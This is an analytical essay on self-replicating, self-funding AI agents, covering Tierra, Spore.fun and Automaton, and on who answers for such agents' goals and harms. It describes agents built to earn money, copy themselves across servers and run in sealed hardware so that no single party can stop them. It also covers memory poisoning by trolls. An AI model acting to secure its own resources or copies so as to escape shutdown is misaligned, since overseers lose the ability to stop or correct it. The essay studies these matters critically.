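# Intelligent digital life forms: whether they need governing, and who answers for their goals

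## What a digital life form is, and what it means to answer for its goals

An intelligent digital life form is software that copies itself, keeps itself running and pursues goals without a person directing it. The idea joins two older subjects. In artificial life, a field that took shape in the late 1980s, researchers study evolution in computer programs. The philosophy and law of responsibility deal with who is responsible when a machine does harm. Engineers have since given AI systems the means to plan, operate other software and spend money. This makes it a practical question, no longer just a thought experiment, whether such software needs public rules and who is responsible for its goals when no single party controls it.

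A digital organism is a program that copies itself with variation, so that some variants spread more than others. An intelligent digital life form is a digital organism that also plans and acts towards goals. Today it is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. Software can meet both definitions without being alive in the biological sense or feeling anything.

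### Tierra

The standard example of a digital organism comes from Tierra, a system created by Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware. Ray first ran it on a laptop on the night of 3 January 1990, according to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992). He expected years of work before anything evolved.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains the mechanism. Ray set aside memory for 60,000 instructions and loaded one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. It located its own beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, requested a free block of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy running. Every program received slices of processor time in turn. Once about 375 copies had filled 80 percent of the space, a routine Ray called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those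 that had made the most errors. Tierra also flipped bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and at a lower rate across the whole memory.

In Tierra, a program of 79 instructions needed slightly less processor time per copy than the original 80-instruction program, so the 79s overtook it. Then programs of only 45 instructions appeared, although Ray thought a program needed around 60 to copy itself. A single flipped bit had turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program, so a program with this flaw measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring still spread because Tierra let programs read and execute each other's memory, though not overwrite it, and the short programs ran the copying routine of a complete program nearby.

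Ray had not planned these programs, which he called parasites. When they grew too numerous, their hosts became scarce and the parasites died back, in the same cycles that ecologists see in predators and prey. Later runs produced hosts that resisted parasites, parasites that overcame the resistance, and "hyper-parasites" that took parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

Ray went further and said he had made life. He counted a system as living if it replicates itself and can evolve without a fixed end point, though he conceded that people were unlikely to agree on any such definition. One can accept all his results without accepting the definition. Even the open-ended evolution had limits. Ray later reported that on one machine, a very short, fast-copying program beat anything more complex.

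### Why the programs could not leave

Ray's first plan was riskier than what he built. According to Levy, he meant to let programs evolve in the native instructions of an isolated personal computer, labelled "containment facility", with metal bars across the disk drive and serial port. Levy compares the danger to the Internet worm that a Cornell student released in November 1988, except that Ray's programs would keep changing and selection would favour those hardest to remove. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos, advised Ray to invent an imaginary computer instead and simulate it inside a real one, so that the programs would consist of instructions no actual processor could execute.

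Ray took the advice and gave three reasons. The most urgent was the threat of evolving viruses. He also wanted to be able to move Tierra to new hardware as old machines became obsolete. Finally, he suspected that real machine code could not support much evolution, since almost any random change breaks it. He noted that this last reason might make the other two moot. Nobody had tested this suspicion when he chose the virtual computer.

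Four years later, in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) sought more room for his programs by asking thousands of volunteers to run Tierra in the background on their networked computers, using idle processor time. Programs would move between machines in search of spare capacity, perhaps circling the planet each day to stay where users were asleep. Ray hoped that this varied environment would favor more complex programs. People could then capture useful programs and breed them, as farmers had bred corn, and "neuter" them before sale so that they could not multiply on a customer's machine.

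The proposal contains an early safety argument for self-copying software. On a real machine the organisms were only data. They could not contact the network themselves. The Tierra program, which did not evolve, carried their messages and would cap the traffic each could generate. Ray adds in *Network Tierra FAQ* that if an organism requested an address outside the reserve, Tierra substituted the nearest address inside it. He also says that organisms could not reach the disk or any other memory. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the design. Any volunteer could switch Tierra off at any time.

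All of this depends on a layer of software that people write and that stays fixed while everything above it changes. Ray compared Tierra to email, which carries messages from uncontrollable and sometimes malicious humans without damaging the network. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because a message is harmless only while nothing at the receiving end treats it as an instruction. Ray could promise that nothing would, because he had also designed the receiving end.

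### What language models add

A language model makes no such clean separation, because the text it reads can change what it does next. By itself it only produces more text, but it becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools and memory so it can carry out tasks over many steps. The software that connects them, including its instructions and limits, is called the harness. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

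Agents differ from Ray's programs in ways that matter for control. They can plan, whereas a Tierran program had no representation of any future state. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler with little human guidance. Agents can also use ordinary tools, such as web browsers and paid online services, so they work in the same environment as people. And they can hold money, because whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls its funds, and software can hold a key. An agent with funds can buy processor time, the scarce resource that the system allocated to programs in Tierra.

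Together, these abilities make possible what Qu and colleagues call a self-sovereign agent, one that pays its own running costs and can persist without any principal. Such an agent may never have disobeyed anybody, so it is not necessarily a rogue agent, which is one that acts outside what its principal authorised. A rogue agent may still depend entirely on its principal's computers and stop when they do. If the model inside an agent is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, the model's developer cannot withdraw it from circulation.

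Qu and colleagues think such agents are possible in the near term, but concede that, as of April 2026, there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Small mistakes accumulate over long tasks, and attempts at self-improvement often break things that used to work. An agent that copies itself is also not necessarily a digital organism, because selection can't act on identical copies. Variation arises when copies acquire different instructions, memories or code.

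### Where goals come from

The word "goal" applies only loosely to software. A Tierran program had no aim in mind, and saying that it "sought" to copy itself only describes what the surviving programs did. An agent's goal here means whatever its behaviour reliably tends towards, and that tendency can have several origins.

The simplest way to give an agent a goal is instruction, in which a principal writes down what the agent should do. Training is less direct. Developers use examples or rewards to adjust a model's parameters until its behaviour looks right, but the resulting tendencies may not be quite the ones they intended, and nobody can read those tendencies from the parameters as they would read a list of rules.

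Selection among copies does not require anyone to write the criteria for success. Ray wrote the conditions under which Tierra favoured small programs, but once parasites existed, a program's success also depended on what the other programs did. He noted a warning that criteria formed this way might diverge from human purposes. Lastly, an agent can revise itself. Qu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent monitors its results, proposes a change to its strategy or code, tests the change, and reverses it if performance drops. Such a loop usually leaves the measure of success, such as profit, unchanged, but an agent that can edit its own instructions could rewrite that measure too.

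Real systems mix these. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) reports a 2022 experiment with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. Smart contracts run as written, and nobody can change them if their makers have made them immutable. Each contract in the experiment sold digital images and, when it had earned enough, produced a mutated copy of itself. On a test network, the line reached 225 contracts. The makers wrote the rule "sell, then copy", but buyers' tastes determined which images, and so which contracts, multiplied. Even in this system, which involved no language model, the question of who chose the contracts' aims has more than one answer.

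### Cause, blame, compensation and prevention

To answer for a harm can mean several things, and people arguing about AI often shift from one meaning to another. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns to walk more efficiently. It finds that galloping saves its battery, gallops through the flat and injures a small child.

The robot caused the injury, but anyone involved may not be to blame, since blame normally requires a person who knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. Compensation is a separate matter, because a law can make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, and insurance or taxation can spread the cost over people who had no part in the accident. A duty to prevent harm applies before the accident, to whoever can reduce the risk. The manufacturer could cap the robot's speed, and the parents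 could keep it out of the child's room.

Matthias is mostly concerned with blame, though he treats moral and legal responsibility together. He argues from the premise that a person can justly bear responsibility only for what she controls. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A user who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A learning machine disrupts this arrangement because it keeps changing its own rules after delivery. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and the user did not command it. The error is also not a defect in the usual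 sense, since a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors.

Matthias writes that programmers turn from coders into creators of "software organisms". He argues that society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, where no person meets the usual conditions of blame for a harm because nobody foresaw or controlled the machine's act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends this reasoning to present-day agents. A user writes the prompt but cannot predict what the agent will do, because it may err or a third party may have planted instructions in something it reads.

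*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts replies to this argument into three groups. Fatalists think nothing can close the gap, deflationists think existing institutions can absorb it, and a range of constructive proposals falls in between. The deflationists have a good point about foresight. A maker who cannot predict which executive will be stranded may still know that somebody will be, and Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer who fails to advertise such dangers may be responsible for selling the lift at all. Compensation and prevention also remain possible when nobody can be blamed. Matthias's claim that society cannot do without these machines is much more persuasive for lifts and medical diagnosis than for software released to live off its own earnings.

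### When nobody can be found, and when nobody can stop it

Two other failures need their own names, since finding someone to blame would cure neither. In an accountability gap, no responsible party can be identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined agent that earns enough to pay for its own server. It keeps running for years after its owner dies, then does some damage, and the injured person has nobody to sue. A living owner can be just as hard to find, because an agent on a blockchain may have an anonymous operator (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

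In an incapacitation gap, a responsible party is known but cannot change or stop the running system. We know that Masumori and colleagues made the image-selling contracts because they signed their paper, yet they write that after deployment "we are not in control of them". However, a contract on Ethereum cannot start a transaction by itself, so theirs acted only when somebody outside called them. The makers had set up the contracts to pay people to do so.

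Incident records suggest that this second problem grows with autonomy. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines 632 incidents in which a way of stopping an AI system was possible but absent. In 506 of them, the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a similar problem inside organisations, which it calls nominal responsibility: the person named on paper has no power to intervene. A new rule or a better job description could supply the missing authority. Among the incidents in *The Law of Stop* that involved autonomous agents, however, 30 lacked the technical means and only 5 lacked the authority. The sample is small, and the paper classified systems from incident titles, but the direction is what one would expect.

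Both gaps can occur at once. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents sealed in hardware that even the person who deployed them cannot open. Its working example is Spore.fun, where agents have bred on a blockchain since 2024. Responsibility there is spread among model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop the agent.

### The dispute

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what to do. Some regard the agent as ordinary software under ordinary law. The think tank interface notes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, already supplies basic principles for harm by agents, though nobody yet knows how courts will apply them. An article on AIhub warns that describing functional independence as moral agency helps people deflect responsibility. Leibo and colleagues think that ownerless agents are a new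 kind of actor and need new institutions, possibly including legal personality, the capacity in law to own property, owe duties and be sued. They do not claim that such agents are conscious. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues for prevention, saying that nobody should permit AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Much of the disagreement depends on whether an agent still has an owner with money and the ability to switch it off, which varies from system to system. Ordinary law can be applied to such an owner, but if there is none, a judgment against a dead owner's estate will not stop the server, and a ban helps only if it came before the release.

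So it makes sense to ask the same questions of each case. What copied itself? It may have been a whole model, a harness with its memory and keys, or a short set of instructions, and the answer determines what someone would have to shut down. Who set its goals, and by which of the routes above? Who could stop it, in practice as well as on paper? Who answered for any harm? These questions are easy to answer for Tierra. Programs a few dozen instructions long copied themselves. Ray wrote the ancestor and set the conditions, and selection shaped its descendants. He could end a run whenever he liked, and the programs caused no harm.

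## Spore.fun: agents that bred on a blockchain

Those questions are harder to answer for Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and his company, Phala Network, launched in December 2024. Its agents issued their own cryptocurrency tokens, paid for their computing from the proceeds and, if the tokens did well enough, produced altered copies of themselves. In *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, Tong (2024) promised they would do this "completely free from human intervention". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a four-month study of the agents, found that people intervened at almost every stage.

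### Truth Terminal

Spore.fun had a forerunner in Truth Terminal, a chatbot that first appeared on X, formerly Twitter, on 17 June 2024. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher and artist, built it by training the open-weight model Llama on conversations with a modified version of another model, Claude Opus. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes the bot as managing its own account and cryptocurrency wallet. Its absurd and provocative posts attracted a following, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin.

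Ayrey had more to do with the posts than this description suggests. Agnew introduces him as the bot's "human operator" in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Ayrey explains in the interview that he selected among the branches of text the model generated and steered towards the ones he found novel. He was unsure whether "the agent" was the model, the bot or the ideas it spread.

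Accounts also differ on who created the token behind the bot's fortune. Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal issued GOAT, a memecoin (a token that people buy mainly because other people are talking about it), whose valuation peaked at about $1 billion. But in their paper with Liu, they write that fans launched it. Agnew, who spoke to Ayrey, likewise credits cryptocurrency traders, so the second version is probably right. The confusion is understandable, because a widely shared post quoted by the Daily Dot claimed that an AI agent had "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million.

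When a bot has a human operator, people may suspect that the operator is doing the work. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes an attempt to rule this out with an agent named TEE_HEE, which had sole control of its X account. The agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders what code it is running and whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or change. This proof can show that nobody is typing the agent's posts, but not that nobody chose its aims, and Nous Research makes an exception for the people who set the system up.

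### How an agent earned and bred

Spore.fun added reproduction to this arrangement. All its agents used the same language model and the same harness, an open-source program called Eliza. A parent passed on a file of settings, which the developers called a genome. It included settings such as how often the agent posted, the style of its prompts and how much money it put into the market for its token.

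A new agent first issued a memecoin on the Solana blockchain through the launch service Pump.fun. It also created an X account from inside its sealed processor and posted memes, price announcements and replies to other users. Money from the token paid the rent on the processor, which belonged to the network Tong had founded.

The agent then had a limited time to raise its token's "fully diluted valuation", the price of one token multiplied by the number that will ever exist, to $500,000. This valuation can be far larger than what people have actually paid for the tokens. In May 2025, for example, the market valued the original agent's token at $1.1 million, while the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

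If an agent reached the threshold, its program copied the settings file, changed some of the values at random, and gave each child its own wallet and token. An agent that missed the deadline (14 days in Hu and Rong's example) deleted itself. They write that any leftover money went into a common treasury. In *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) describe slightly different rules, in which an agent died when its valuation fell below a certain level and its money went back to its parent. They also report that each successful parent could have two children.

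So each agent reproduced by copying a short list of settings and the harness needed to act on it. Because the settings varied, the agents count as digital organisms. They could also plan, using the language model. Whether they were intelligent digital life forms depends on whether anyone was directing them.

### Fourteen agents in five generations

Hu and Rong wanted to know whether evolution would keep producing new behaviour in an open environment, since Tierra and similar closed worlds had stopped producing it after an early burst. Between January and April 2025 they collected the original agent's posts on X, 946 of its own and 16,268 replies, which add up to 17,214, slightly fewer than the total they state. They also examined blockchain records of token launches, prices and reproduction, and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. Because the posts all come from one agent,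 they are better evidence of how it dealt with the public than of what its descendants inherited.

The basic mechanism worked, in that agents posted, paid their rent and reproduced when they reached the threshold. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six agents, then four, then one. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants were gone and only the original was still running.

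The developers had not expected investors to arrive so fast. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that large sums flowed into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. The developers also had not expected automated buyers, known as snipers, to target the launches. The wallets that funded new agents were publicly visible, so snipers could watch them and buy up a child's first tokens before ordinary buyers could. This left the new agent with hardly any market to support it. Hu and Rong write that the sniping wiped out "Generation 1". They may be referring to the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent outlived all the others.

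The developers responded by rewriting the launch code. Their first patch spread a child's funds over seven trial launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers lost out and complained of a "pre-announced rug", a "rug" being slang for when promoters abandon a token after people have bought it. A second patch had the agent make trial launches in random phases, drop any that attracted suspicious buying, and announce the token's address only when early trading looked genuine.

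The agents' memories caused other trouble. Each agent stored every mention and reply it received, and these influenced what it wrote later. Anyone with an X account could therefore add to an agent's memory, even though the sealed processor kept the machine's owner out of it. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start using it too.

Hu and Rong were most struck by a disagreement between Adam and Eve, which had identical settings. A developer proposed letting the community contribute "DNA" to their children. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote a memo that turned these replies into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would have no protection against snipers, which meant that many would die and a few might do spectacularly well. Eve's would accept human proposals, limit how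 much any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of their funds for particular purposes.

Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different experiences over about two weeks and call it a kind of cultural speciation. Two agents are weak evidence for that. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the replies might have differed even if the memories had been identical. The names may also have had an effect, since language models are trained on many texts about Adam and Eve. Separating these explanations would require asking many copies the same question, some with shared memories and some without. And it was Tong who decided that a pair of posts should determine how later generations lived.

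### Who was in control

Phala advertises Spore.fun as a system in which agents "evolve without human intervention". This is partly true, since Hu and Rong found that the copying routine ran as written each time, and no person was supposed to operate an agent directly after launch.

The snipers are the clearest evidence against the claim. Hu and Rong describe an arms race between predators and prey and compare it to Tierra. But Tierra's hosts evolved their resistance to parasites without Ray's help, whereas the settings of Spore.fun's agents evolved no such defence. The developers wrote one, saw that it hurt ordinary buyers and wrote a better one.

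According to Chaffer and colleagues, people who held a parent's token also voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. Phala writes elsewhere that the agents evolve through "community-driven governance", which is hard to reconcile with its advertisement. In the same text, Phala warns that people could buy influence by staking large sums just before a vote closed and withdrawing them right after. It planned to encrypt the votes so that nobody could see the running count. That would make the voting fairer, but people would still be choosing the agents' purpose.

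Hu and Rong report that the developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* contradicts this, treating Spore.fun as a case where nobody has that power, but Hu and Rong are the better source because they interviewed the developers. X could also restrict the agents. It caps accounts at 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and adopted a policy in April 2025 that lets it suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. The original agent averaged roughly 140 posts a day, far below the cap, but a suspension would have cut it off from the people who bought its token.

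Having a wallet did not change this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that whoever runs an agent's models or servers can still shut them down, however much money the agent holds. Hu and colleagues distinguish autonomy, where an agent acts without constant supervision but somebody could still take over, from sovereignty, where nobody can override it. The Spore.fun agents had a good deal of autonomy but very little sovereignty. Hu and Rong expect this to change once the services agents depend on are decentralised. If so, future agents would be harder to stop, but no more reliable. Hu and colleagues warn that making an agent tamper-proof can make things worse if its decisions are bad or an attacker has corrupted it.

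### What the market selected

Hu and Rong conclude that hype influenced the agents' prospects more than any trait in their original design. Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted investors before either agent had had time to do much, and snipers could ruin a launch whatever the agent's settings were. This undermines Tong's argument that an agent which makes money must have strong "DNA", because the argument assumes that agents make money because of their settings. With only thirteen descendants, and with the developers changing the launch code at the same time, it would be very difficult to show that any particular mutation had helped.

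An agent could breed if traders put a high enough price on its token soon after launch. It did not have to be truthful or useful, and its buyers did not have to make a profit. A later crash in the token's price might kill the parent, so there was some pressure to last, but any existing children would have their own tokens and wallets. Tong hoped the experiment would hasten artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task, but the test for reproduction did not measure progress towards that. It favoured skill at attracting buyers quickly, which may need very little intelligence for a memecoin.

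More than one person is responsible for that goal. By choosing valuation as the measure of success, Tong and his developers arguably let the market set the goal, and they can fairly answer for that choice. Traders supplied the valuations, but each was presumably trying to make money and did not need a view about what sort of agent should exist. The token holders who voted on a child's purpose were more like breeders, since they chose traits deliberately.

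### Losses, consent and responsibility

Hu and Rong end by applying four ethical principles to the experiment: doing good, avoiding harm, fairness and explainability. They argue that these principles become more urgent when agents that change unpredictably can cost people money, including people who only use the same blockchain. They use an agent's "pain" to mean failures such as running out of funds, and do not claim that the agents suffered.

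Hu and Rong see a dilemma in the anti-sniper patches. The agents' lines might have died out at once without the patches, but with them the agents may have been living in what the researchers call a "digital terrarium", with people managing the conditions. This seriously limits what the experiment can show about evolution in the wild. It seems less of a problem ethically, because traders gain nothing from a purer experiment, and the developers had good reason to write a patch if it would have protected traders.

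Hu and Rong leave open the harder question of who should answer for an agent's children and grandchildren. They consider the original developers, the people who chose to trade with the agents, and the agents themselves, though they think the last option would be problematic in law and in practice. Each generation made it more difficult for the developers to foresee what an agent would do, but did not reduce their ability to prevent harm, because the kill switch worked on a grandchild as well as on a child. The developers' responsibility therefore shrank with each generation if it depends on foresight, but not if it depends on control. There was no accountability gap, because Tong had put his name to the project, and no incapacitation gap as long as the developers could switch agents off.

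Investors' consent might relieve the developers of some of this responsibility. Tong told readers not to invest lightly or entrust their savings to the system, which is more candid than much cryptocurrency marketing. However, the agents could survive only if people invested, and they spent their days posting to attract buyers. Readers of the launch text also could not have weighed the danger from snipers, because the developers had not foreseen it. Hu and Rong ask whether anyone explained the risks well enough. They infer that some traders lost money but do not estimate how much, so the size of the harm is unknown.

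They also ask whether researchers should do this kind of work. If evolution produces lasting novelty only in an open system, then researchers who want to study it must expose their programs to real people, and the risk rises as the models improve. But the experiment only weakly supports the claim that an open system produces lasting novelty. Evolution stopped on Spore.fun too, after five generations, and much of the novelty before then came from the developers and the snipers.

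The project seems to have become inactive since then. Solana Compass' *Spore* (2026), an entry in a directory of Solana blockchain projects, reports that the original agent has not posted since 24 January 2026, though it used to post many times a day. In October 2026 the counters on the Spore.fun website were blank, and the token was more than 99 percent below its peak, though it still had about 18,500 holders. Nobody has announced a shutdown. The agent may have run out of money, X may have blocked it, or the developers may have switched it off.

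## Automaton and the self-sovereign agent: software that must earn its keep

Spore.fun's agents got their money from traders who bought their tokens. Sigil Wen, a Canadian engineer, wanted agents to earn money by working. In February 2026 he released Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source harness for agents that must find paying customers or stop running. The software connects existing language models to a wallet and a rented server. That is more ordinary than "the birth of superintelligent life", which Wen announced in a launch post quoted in David Christopher's *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article for the cryptocurrency publication Bankless.

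### How an automaton runs

A person starts an automaton by installing the software and supplying a name, the creator's wallet address and a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's instructions. The software gives the agent its own wallet and starts a loop. On each turn, the language model reads a summary of its situation, including its remaining money, then chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result. It can write and run programs, rent servers, register web addresses and pay for more use of the model.

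The agent's balance determines which of four tiers it is in. With enough money, it uses the most capable models. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, then does very little except look for income. At zero it stops. Conway Research writes, "This is not a punishment. It is physics," but the company wrote this rule and also sells the computing that the agent has to pay for.

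An automaton that does well may copy itself. It rents another server, puts money in a new wallet and writes the child's genesis prompt. The copy consists of the harness and its new instructions, while the language model stays on its provider's machines. In Spore.fun a program altered a few settings at random, but an automaton's model writes its child's instructions, so the child's goal can vary too. An automaton can also change its own code as it runs, and it keeps a file describing who it is "becoming". The software records each change for the creator to inspect.

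### Three laws

Every automaton carries a written constitution, which it cannot edit and passes on to its children. The first law forbids harming people physically, financially or psychologically, and it overrides everything else, including the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living by honest work and forbids spam and scams. Under the third, the agent must not deny what it is or misrepresent what it does, but it owes nothing to strangers and should guard its reasoning and instructions against manipulation.

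COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* compares the automaton's laws to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction and objects that a constitution is not alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. That seems right, because locking the file guarantees only that the words stay the same. Whether the model follows them depends on its training and on how it interprets phrases such as "genuine value" in situations nobody foresaw. The lock also restrains only the agent. The software's licence lets anyone alter the code, so a user could delete the first law before starting an automaton.

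The third law matters most to people an automaton has harmed. It gives the creator full audit rights but gives none to strangers, including a customer the automaton has defrauded. Each automaton registers an identity on a blockchain, but that identity is its wallet, which need not reveal who started the automaton.

### "No human operator required"

Conway Research includes this phrase in its definition of an automaton. It is a fair description of a single turn of the loop, since nobody has to log in or approve a payment, but it describes the whole arrangement poorly. A person writes the first genesis prompt. The software also has commands that let the creator read the agent's logs and add money to its account, so an automaton with a generous creator can keep running without earning anything. The constitution also treats the creator differently from everyone else, and at least at the start,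 the creator looks very much like a principal.

The agents also depend on Wen's company because they run on Conway Cloud, which rents them servers and access to models without requiring a human account. Wen writes in the documentation that he has bought more servers to provide "more homes for automatons". Whoever owns those servers can presumably switch them off. Bankless adds that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at meaningful scale.

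The models an automaton runs on come from other companies, which can also cut it off. Conway Research lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. Kimi is open-weight, but somebody still has to run it on expensive hardware. Several parties could therefore stop an automaton on Conway Cloud, so its lack of a daily supervisor does not create an incapacitation gap.

### Registrations and earnings

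*Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026), an article for the cryptocurrency outlet PANews, reported that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days of the launch, but gave no source for the number. Wen claimed in an interview that thousands of agents were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Both figures are the project's own claims, or close to it, and the larger one probably counts all launches, including agents that soon stopped.

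The number of registered agents can be very different from the number still running. Tiphis published *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post supposedly written by an agent named Fortune Cat after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had started 371 child agents to do short tasks, and all of them had stopped. If every child registered, about fifty agents like Fortune Cat would account for all 18,000 registrations.

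There is much less evidence of income. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes the project's website's claim that the first automaton "is earning", but gives no amount. The Fortune Cat post lists several "revenue models that actually work", such as writing technical articles for tips, but reports no revenue. It puts the agent's remaining credit at about $7.61 and ends by asking for a tip. Nobody has verified that an agent wrote the post.

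*An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, a post by the programmer vmxd, describes an unnamed project whose tagline matches Automaton's. A user had reported running the agent for 14 days, during which it completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on the language model and earned nothing. Its goals included "Create live proposal batch #265" and compiling a list of prospects, so it was producing sales material without having any customers. vmxd admired the code but thought the engineers had solved the easier problem, because a wallet lets an agent spend money but doesn't help it find buyers.

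vmxd reports this single run second-hand, and a better genesis prompt might have produced better results. Still, the agent finished about twenty goals a day at roughly 14 cents each, and as far as anyone can tell, no one wanted any of them, so completed tasks are a bad measure of self-support.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes a separate Japanese experiment that gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five ran out of money, and the sixth, Sami, was still running after five months. But *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, published by samiopenlife, apparently the same agent's blog, reports a single paid job, a bot for an early client. If both accounts are accurate, Sami's original $600 and $50 of income covered only $650 of the $2,370 it had spent, so it was not self-employed, and somebody else must have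 paid the remaining $1,720.

Machines have earned money in narrower settings. MIT Media Lab's *Gaka-chu* describes a robot painter that sold four paintings in six months, bought its own supplies and repaid its investors. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or around ten cents a post before costs, which their paper does not give.

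This evidence is not a fair sample. People who lose money often blog about it, while someone whose agent has found a profitable niche has good reason to keep quiet. The applicant for PetriLabs, a project that sought funding on Manifund, writes that there is almost no data on how agents behave when failure has real and irreversible consequences. The applicant wanted the money to gather such data and so had an interest in saying it was scarce, but the claim is consistent with everything above.

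Speculators found a quicker way to make money from Automaton, which didn't require a working automaton. Nancy reports that members of the community launched a token called CONWAY, whose market value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. The token's promoters said part of the trading fees would go to Wen.

### Buterin's objection

On 19 February, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, told Wen that he was wrong. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his argument that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. By feedback distance he seems to mean how much an AI system does before a person sees the result and can correct it. He wrote that a longer distance produces "slop" today instead of anything people need, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous,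 a longer distance will raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. He thought the task now was to choose the direction of AI progress, since it did not need to be faster.

vmxd's example supports the first half of this. An agent that writes a 265th batch of proposals has gone a long time without anyone telling it to stop. The second half is a prediction about much more capable systems, and an agent that lost $39 is hardly evidence for it either way.

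ChainCatcher reports that Buterin also denied the agents were truly autonomous, because their models came from centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This complaint is in tension with his worry about safety, since the companies' control over the models is one of the few reliable ways to stop such an agent. If Wen responded by moving everything to open-weight models on computers that no single company owned, Buterin's safety worry would become more reasonable.

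Wen does not seem to have replied to Buterin directly, but in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, he argues that building autonomous agents in the open is safer. Others defended him. Nancy quotes Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, who thought it futile to tell people what not to build and wanted developers to shape the platforms these agents run on. Nader Dabit, a former head of developer relations at Eigen Labs, said that cryptocurrency needed more strange experiments and that bad ideas could be left to fail on their own.

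Dabit's defence works well as long as the person running the experiment bears the loss, but it is weaker if the agent can hurt strangers before the idea fails. Dai's answer is closer to Buterin's position than it first appears, because someone who shapes a platform also decides what agents may do on it. Bankless similarly favours running more of these experiments, but in controlled settings.

### Four properties and four levels

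Two months after the launch, Qu and colleagues set out what an agent would need to be self-sovereign. It would have to work without real-time human oversight, and obtain and spend enough resources to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor. It would also have to be able to continue on other computers if one failed, so that no single party could easily shut it down, and to adapt when prices, rules or tasks changed.

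They arrange these properties in four levels. A Level 1 agent can carry out long tasks with tools, but a sponsor pays for everything and can end it by cutting off access. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host, which can stop it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, so others keep running if one stops. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code well enough to cope with a changing environment.

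Automaton has features from all four levels, since its agents hold wallets, copy themselves and edit their code. But the levels are cumulative, so an agent that cannot cover its costs has not reached Level 2, even if it copies itself. On the public evidence, most automatons belong at Level 1, with their creators as sponsors. Even a profitable one would not reach Level 3 if all its copies ran on Conway Cloud, because one company could remove them all.

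### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when, over some period such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

The last item is easy to overlook, but an agent that needs three tries to finish a job has to pay for all three. In the 14-day run that vmxd describes, the model alone cost about $2.80 a day, so even with free servers the agent would have had to earn that much every day. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose makers report a running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day for an agent that runs around the clock.

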